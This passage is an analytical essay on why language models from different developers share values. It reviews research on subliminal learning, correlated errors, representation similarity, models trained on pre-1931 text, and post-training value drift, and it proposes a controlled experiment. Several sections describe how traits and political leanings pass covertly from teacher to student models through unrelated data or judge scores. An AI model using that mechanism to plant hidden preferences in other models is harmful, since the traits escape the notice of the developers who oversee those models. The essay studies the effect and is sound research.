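The student came to prefer owls, although nothing in its training mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*. It occurred mainly when the teacher and student started as the same model or closely matched ones.

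Blank and colleagues think the preference passes to the student through a shift in the teacher's internal state. Inside a model, every input becomes a long list of numbers, and telling the teacher that it loves owls shifts those lists in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the teacher talk about owls, but it also slightly changes the random numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce that output acquires nearly the same shift, and with it the preference for owls. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift in the teacher but left the instruction in place, the effect on the student almost disappeared.

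This would also explain why the student has to start from the same model. In a network with different weights, the shift that produces a love of owls has different side effects on numbers. When Blank and colleagues shifted a model called OLMo towards various traits, it got worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written when it had the same traits.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open models when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions before each question. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 percent of answers if the test began with the same standard instruction as the training examples, but in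 only 12.9 percent without that instruction. Still, Cloud and colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Later work has found other routes:

- *Paraphrases.* *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had teachers reword ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the students.
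- *Scores.* Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a trait could pass to a student through the scores a judge model gave during training. They established this in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment.
- *Different architectures.* *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding that ordinary text can carry a trait between models with different architectures, where number sequences had mostly failed.

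If the last finding holds up, separate starting weights don't protect a model from acquiring hidden preferences. But ordinary distillation is probably a bigger concern when we compare rival companies' models. A student model can learn a teacher's values directly from its answers to moral questions, without any hidden signal.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how 30 traits transfer to one another and found clusters of traits that recurred across models. If two models share three odd preferences from one cluster, a single act of copying might explain all three, so they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence.

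### Errors in common

When we can't inspect the weights or the training text, shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, for the same reason that they help scholars trace manuscripts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that already had answers. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

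The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average correlation was about the same when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. Human forecasters' errors, by comparison, typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because both errors in each pair contain the same outcome. Two people who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Suppose instead that half the answers are yes and two people independently pick random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses a variance of 0.04, so the errors will correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than any of the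 three models' correlations.

A better analysis would separate the questions that ended in yes from those that ended in no. The outcome is constant within each group, so only the forecasts can produce a correlation. Since some events surprise everyone, the analysis should also subtract the forecasts of Metaculus's human users, which were much more accurate, from the models' forecasts. If the models still erred in the same direction, that would be good evidence of a common source. On average, all three models overestimated the chance of a yes by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is a hint of such a shared error.

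Under the formula for the effective number of cases, ten models whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent models. This is the right figure for someone averaging the ten models' forecasts, because why the errors coincide doesn't matter for that purpose. But it underestimates how many separate sources the models had if some of the correlation comes from surprising events.

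Even a genuine shared error wouldn't show which source the models had in common. Spiro suggests overlapping text, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible sources, but his study can't distinguish between them.

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, makes a stronger case for text. He asked four models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. The models tended to go wrong on the same kinds of questions, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 after he allowed for how common each feature is. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. If each had been wrong 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, we would expect about 24.

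Some questions are harder than others, which would also produce shared errors. And 75 of the 172 concern whether a script had a religious use, where the models usually answered yes but the answer in Fukui's database was no. The line between religious and other uses isn't always clear, so some of these disagreements may be mistakes in the database. The other 97 are harder to explain that way. Fukui attributes the pattern to the text that all four models learned from, which is plausible for obscure facts. But he didn't compare models trained on different text, so his results can't confirm that explanation.

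### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Models might also become alike because they are all learning about the same world. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a common picture of reality. A *representation* is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. If each of two networks computes similar lists for "dog" and "wolf" and a very different one for "teapot," they organise the three in the same way.

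Huh and colleagues found that stronger models were more similar in which inputs they represented as close neighbours, even when one model had learned from text and the other from images. If separately trained networks arrive at the same solution because it works, this similarity is due to common pressure. But networks with similar architectures might represent inputs alike even before training.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, checked this with a standard index called CKA (centred kernel alignment). For each network, we make a table of how similar it treats every pair of inputs, and centre the values. If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the two networks' entries for inputs i and j, then

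CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity between the tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It can be high even if the networks use different internal numbers, as long as they treat the same inputs as alike.

Usama and Chang gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions with random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 between pairs of untrained networks and 0.612 between pairs of trained ones. Untrained networks also scored higher on a nearest-neighbour measure like the one Huh and colleagues used, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from their architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

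A similarity score means little without an untrained baseline. Untrained networks can have a CKA of 0.864, so a CKA of 0.8 between two companies' models would not look like a sign that they had learned the same things.

This baseline has several limits, though. The 0.612 figure for trained models seems to depend heavily on which layers it includes. In the same paper, trained models score 0.830 on easy problems and 0.897 on hard ones. They score 0.875 in the layers before an answer becomes detectable and 0.274 in the layers after that point. The 0.612 presumably combines both kinds of layers.

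CKA can also be high for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned. If a network turns each of 800 inputs into thousands of random numbers, every input will be about equally unlike every other. Two such networks will have nearly identical tables and a CKA close to 1. Usama and Chang acknowledge that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of inputs to numbers per input, and this may have raised the score of the untrained networks.

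Finally, we can't simply subtract one score from the other, because training might replace the similarity that came from architecture with learned similarity. In that case, the whole 0.612 would be learned.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, got the opposite result with a different measure. They rotated one model's representations to match another's as closely as possible, then checked whether the direction from one input to another was the same in both models. Untrained networks scored close to 0, while trained language models averaged 0.73 with each other and 0.31 with image models. So whether training makes representations more alike depends on what we measure.

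### Same text, different random starts

An untrained baseline shows how similar two models can be without any training text. For the opposite comparison, we need models that share everything except their *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied sets of small models. The models in each set had the same architecture and training text and differed only in their seed. They compared the probabilities these models gave to the next token in the same passages.

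They found four phases:

1. For about 16 steps of training, the models all made nearly uniform guesses.
2. Up to about step 256, they quickly became more alike as they learned how common each word is.
3. Up to about step 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use the context of each word.
4. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest never did.

The models' predictions kept improving throughout, including in the third phase, so models can all get better at the same task while becoming less alike. At the end of training, they agreed most on common words and grammatical words such as "the," and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They agreed less on rare words than they had before training began.

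So even models with the same architecture and training text can make different predictions, at least when they are this small. The largest had 410 million weights, a tiny fraction of a modern chatbot's. We could test values the same way. If two companies' models agree about as closely as two models that differ only in their random seed, their values could come entirely from shared text and design. If the companies' models agree much less, some of what they learned must differ.

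Neither baseline shows whether two models are similar because they share training text or because both reflect the structure of the world. Two models may place "dog" near "wolf" because dogs resemble wolves or because both were trained on the same encyclopaedia. Shang and colleagues say in an appendix that fully separating these explanations is difficult for large models and remains an open question. Their best evidence is the similarity between image models and language models, which learned from different kinds of data. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, often for the same websites, so the two kinds of data aren't completely independent. Models trained only on old text offer a more direct comparison.

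### Similar representations, different values

The Platonic hypothesis is about how models represent the world. Even if it is right, two agents with the same picture of the world can want different things. A poacher and a gamekeeper, for example, both need to know where the deer sleep, but for different purposes. In work on subliminal learning, two students started as the same language model, and one learned to prefer owls and the other wolves. Their weights are almost the same, and presumably so is their knowledge of animals.

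Usama and Chang's results show that similar representations don't even guarantee similar answers to factual questions. In the middle layers, pairs of models had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.906 on problems where they gave the same answer and a slightly higher 0.951 where they gave different ones.

Shared knowledge can bring two models' choices closer together, for example on where the Federal Reserve should set interest rates, but only if the models already have the same goal. If one model's goal were low unemployment and the other's were high unemployment, a better understanding of economics would make their choices differ more consistently.

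## Changing the training text or the post-training

Two companies' models may agree because their training text overlaps or because their post-training is similar, and comparing more products won't settle which. The 106 models that Zhang and colleagues compared, for example, differ in text, post-training, size and age at once. An experimenter who trains the models can change one of these and keep the rest fixed. If the models then agree less, the change caused the drop.

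### Four kinds of pair

The simplest design uses two training texts and two kinds of post-training. Training a model on each combination gives four kinds of pairs of models to compare. The similarities in this table are invented.

| | Same post-training | Different post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Same text** | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| **Different text** | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The models in the top left pair differ only in their random seed, so their similarity of 0.95 is about as high as two models could reach. Changing the post-training lowers the similarity by 0.35 and changing the text lowers it by 0.10, so in this example shared post-training accounts for more of the agreement. Changing both lowers it by 0.45, the sum of the two effects. The effects don't have to add up. If the bottom right figure were 0.60, changing the text would matter only for models with the same post-training.

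The two training texts have to differ in substance. Two random halves of the web have no pages in common, but they contain the same opinions in about the same proportions.

### Models trained on old text

One way to make the training text very different is to use only old writing. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out in *Introducing talkie* that modern models are all closely related, because their developers trained them on the web or on the outputs of models that learned from it. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a twin with the same architecture on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, using the same amount of computation.

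Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from scanning errors and differences in subject matter. In their experiments, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old pages achieved 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. A simple clean-up of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70 percent.

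So the twins differ in ability as well as training text. In a comparison of their values, talkie's erratic answers might be mistaken for unusual values. A smaller or less trained modern model with about the same ability as talkie would be a useful third model to compare.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with an earlier cutoff. It has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 percent of them from books in Harvard's library. They also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Unlike a single pair of models, a family like this can show whether answers shift gradually as the cutoff moves forward, as they should if the training text determines a model's values.

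Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to the way libraries date journals. Libraries may date every volume of a journal by the year the journal was founded, so the later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 passed the filter.

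Such leaks seem rare. Even under lenient marking, TypewriterLM showed knowledge of at most 0.6 percent of the post-cutoff events it was asked about. But it recalled only about a fifth of the earlier events, so it may have learned more about later ones than the test could detect. Luo and colleagues say leaked social values would be harder to find than leaked facts. Support for equal pay, unlike a mention of the United Nations, could come from text written before or after 1930.

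### Ten disagreements out of twelve

The obvious next step is to ask talkie and its twin the same moral questions. Levine and colleagues compared only the two models' abilities, and the main tests of TypewriterLM likewise measured language, reasoning and historical knowledge.

The best evidence about talkie's moral judgements comes from Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*. In an experiment with 240 people, they found that a conversation with talkie changed people's belief that morals have declined over the past century. As part of the experiment, talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed 12 sentences with a verdict and a reason, including one about a wife who takes a paid job although her husband earns enough for them both. The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten. For example, talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable" and marriage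 between people of different races "unsuccessful."

Yakura and colleagues chose the 12 questions because they were contested, so disagreement on ten of them does not imply a thorough disagreement about morality. They started with more than 400 survey questions, and for one of the two main sources they first ranked the questions by how much American opinion had changed. None of the 12 is about theft or breaking a promise, for example. If the models agreed on 88 questions about matters like these and on two of the 12, they would agree on 90 percent of the 100.

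GPT-5.5 also did not take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers had to make it choose. Talkie's answers about euthanasia and hitting children were divided when the researchers repeated each question.

Yakura and colleagues compared eight of talkie's positions with the oldest Gallup polls on the same subjects, dating from 1936 to 1969. Talkie's position matched the majority's in five. Coin tosses would match at least five about 36 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie expresses the opinions of its period. The test is also somewhat biased against talkie, because some of the polls came decades after its training text ends, and the people who wrote books and newspapers before 1931 were not typical of the public.

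Even if we accept the ten disagreements, they don't isolate the effect of the training text, because talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size, ability and post-training. That puts them in the bottom right cell of the table. Yakura and colleagues say that talkie's modern twin would be a closer comparison and leave it for future work. Neither paper compares the twins' values, although the modern twin is part of the talkie release.

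### How modern values get back in

Talkie's chat version has a further problem, which is that a modern model helped to train it. Its post-training had three stages:

1. Levine and colleagues turned old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and similar works into questions and answers, and trained talkie on them.
2. Talkie answered a new set of prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how well each answer followed the instructions. Further training made the answers Claude preferred more likely.
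3. Talkie had conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, and Levine and colleagues trained it on a selection of them.

They acknowledge that this makes talkie more modern. After the second stage, an earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in numbered lists, like a modern website. The judge was supposed to rate how well talkie followed instructions, but a judge may also give higher marks to answers whose values it shares. Kim and Choi's work on subliminal learning suggests that a judge can sometimes pass a trait to a model through its scores alone.

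It isn't clear whether this affected the 12 moral judgements. *Time Machine Experiments* says in one appendix that the historical model had no instruction tuning, but in another it refers to the instruction-tuned version that participants used. If the judgements came from the instruction-tuned version, Claude's influence probably made talkie more like GPT-5.5, so that influence can't easily explain why the two models disagreed. It would be a much bigger problem for a study that found agreement.

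Luo and colleagues took more care with TypewriterLM, whose training answers could contain only words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this." They trained one version on about 1,000 of these answers, with questions written by Claude Opus and checked by people. For another version, they trained TypewriterLM to write the questions, which gave them 287,860 question-answer pairs. A modern model still helped choose which pairs to keep, so some modern influence remains, but much less than if a modern model had written the answers freely.

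Even a model with no modern influence would share older sources with modern models. The web contains the King James Bible, Shakespeare and the novels of Dickens, along with millions of pages by people who grew up with them. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century, so it includes the arguments of the abolitionists and their opponents. If talkie and its twin both condemned slavery, their agreement would be historically unsurprising, and we couldn't count their answers as independent evidence.

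This makes disagreement between the twins more informative than agreement. If they had the same post-training and still gave reliably different moral judgements, the difference in training text would have to be the cause. If they agreed, they might both have inherited their values from Victorian England. A model trained on Classical Chinese works written before regular contact with Europe would be a better test of convergence, because its text would share far fewer sources with the English web.

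### Two sets of examples

Experiments on post-training are much cheaper, because researchers can start with a company's released base model (one that has had only pretraining). *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used four such models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on two popular collections of examples. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains artificial tasks with answers generated by a model.

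To track the models' values during training, the researchers asked them 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model gave five free-text answers to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the subject, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent of them.

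The two collections gave the same model different values, though neither was meant to teach values. In the smaller Llama model, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that share by only 1 point but raised support for immigration by 15. These changes match the training examples. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers sampled were neutral, while 67 percent of those from Alpaca were supportive.

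WildChat made both Llama and Qwen models more neutral, although an American company had pretrained one family and a Chinese company the other. This similarity came from transmission, because both models had learned to imitate GPT-3.5. Someone who saw only the finished models might have thought that the two companies had independently adopted a cautious attitude to politics.

After fine-tuning, most developers use *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three versions of this and concluded that it changes values very little, but with one standard collection of pairs, support for action on climate change rose by 1, 20 or 27 points, depending on the version. Most of the changes were smaller, probably because the better and worse answers in standard collections usually differ in style rather than in opinion.

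A test of that explanation used 9,453 prompts, each with two answers arguing opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, one version of preference optimisation shifted the model's probability of support by 0.53. Another version produced no shift, because it penalises a model for moving far from where it started. Two developers could therefore train on identical examples and get models with different values.

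### Mixing two groups' opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the examples more precisely. They used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ, including 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans. They made 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They put each of three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) through five training sequences. One was fine-tuning alone, and the others added preference optimisation, training with rewards, or both.

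A model's score for agreement with one group was the share of its answers that matched that group, counting only answers that matched one of the two groups. After fine-tuning alone, Llama's score for agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture. The models' scores were also more extreme than the mixtures. Llama scored 0.72 when 60 percent of the answers in the examples were Democratic, and 0.26 when 40 percent were. The effect was weaker in one of the longer training sequences, where the score reached 0.74 only with 80 percent Democratic answers in the last stage.

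These shifts are much larger than the differences between random seeds. Liu and colleagues repeated the training on party opinions with three seeds, and the scores typically varied by 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. The gap between 0.26 and 0.72 is about six times the larger figure. But all three runs began with the same pretrained model and differed only in post-training, so they don't show how much two separately pretrained models would differ.

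The more serious doubt is whether the models learned opinions, because part of the shift is a measurement artefact. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too. A model that had learned Democratic opinions would choose the same opinion wherever it appeared, but these models usually switched sides, as they would if they had learned to pick low numbers. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, in some cases by more than half of the full scale.

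A habit of picking low numbers could also explain why the scores moved in the same direction, though by less, on questions the training hadn't covered. *Value Drifts* doesn't have this problem because its models answered in their own words. It is better evidence that post-training changes values, although it controls the examples less precisely.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models pass on their leanings to models that learn from their answers. The teachers, pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings, answered questions about mathematics, general knowledge and the meaning of pronouns. Smaller models that learned from these answers came to lean slightly towards their teachers' side on the survey questions. Opposing teachers' scores differed by about 63 points on average, and their students' scores by 1.5 to 5.6 points on the questions used to train the teachers.

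The effect is small, and some of it may come from number-picking habits too, but it also occurred when the teachers wrote out answers to math problems. It appeared in students from the Qwen and OLMo families as well as Llama. The result supports the worry about talkie, since it suggests that a modern model could pass on some of its leanings while helping with harmless tasks.

### Whether pretraining text drives the agreement

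Mazeika and colleagues suggested that models' preferences grow more alike because their pretraining texts overlap. Neither study of post-training supports this, since both found that post-training can quickly give models from rival companies similar leanings and give copies of the same model different ones. That fits the other explanation, that developers have been aiming at similar targets.

But neither study tested the effect of changing the training text. The Llama, Qwen and OLMo models probably learned from overlapping web pages, and nobody outside the companies that made Llama and Qwen knows how much overlap there is. *Value Drifts* explicitly leaves the influence of pretraining for later work. When Liu and colleagues gave the base models their survey questions, the models chose the first option at least 95 percent of the time, regardless of its content. Those answers don't show what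 the models value, so the researchers had no baseline for measuring change.

Even if post-training can determine a model's values, it may not determine most of them in practice. Developers' examples cover some moral questions heavily and others not at all. On a question they don't cover, such as whether to keep a promise to someone who has died, a model may still rely mainly on what it learned from its pretraining text. The disagreements between talkie and GPT-5.5 are consistent with pretraining text having a strong influence, but they are only weak evidence for it because the two models differ in so many other ways.

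### The missing experiment

A small version would need no new training. The base versions of talkie and its twin could complete the same moral sentences many times, as in *Time Machine Experiments*. Completing a sentence doesn't require a model to understand numbered options, and without post-training Claude has no influence on the results. The sentences should cover ordinary moral questions as well as contested ones. The comparison would show whether the training text makes a difference before post-training, but not whether that difference survives it.

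The full experiment would fill all four cells of the table. It would also need models of several sizes, because it is meant to explain why stronger models agree more. With two training texts, three sizes and three random seeds, researchers would pretrain 18 models. Applying each kind of post-training to a separate copy of every model would produce 36. Training this many models of Talkie's size is probably too expensive, but models with one or two billion weights might be large enough to show a trend.

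Several precautions follow from the problems with the existing studies:

- People should write the post-training examples, since examples from a modern model would bring its values with them.
- The modern text should contain artificial scanning errors, so that both texts are equally hard to learn from.
- The test should use questions that the post-training didn't cover, and the models should answer in their own words.
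- The analysis should correct for noise and subtract the average human answer.

If overlapping training text causes the agreement, larger models trained on the same text should be more alike than smaller ones, even when their post-training differs, and models trained on different texts should show no such trend. If post-training causes it, the trend should appear among models with the same post-training, whatever text they were trained on. Both trends could appear at once, and comparing their strength would then show which cause matters more.

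The most interesting result would be for models that differ in both training text and post-training to grow more alike in their values as they become more capable. If this happened with models trained on Classical Chinese and on the modern web, using post-training examples written by people who had never met, neither a shared text nor a shared design could easily explain it. The researchers would know how different the texts and the post-training were, whereas someone comparing today's products would not.
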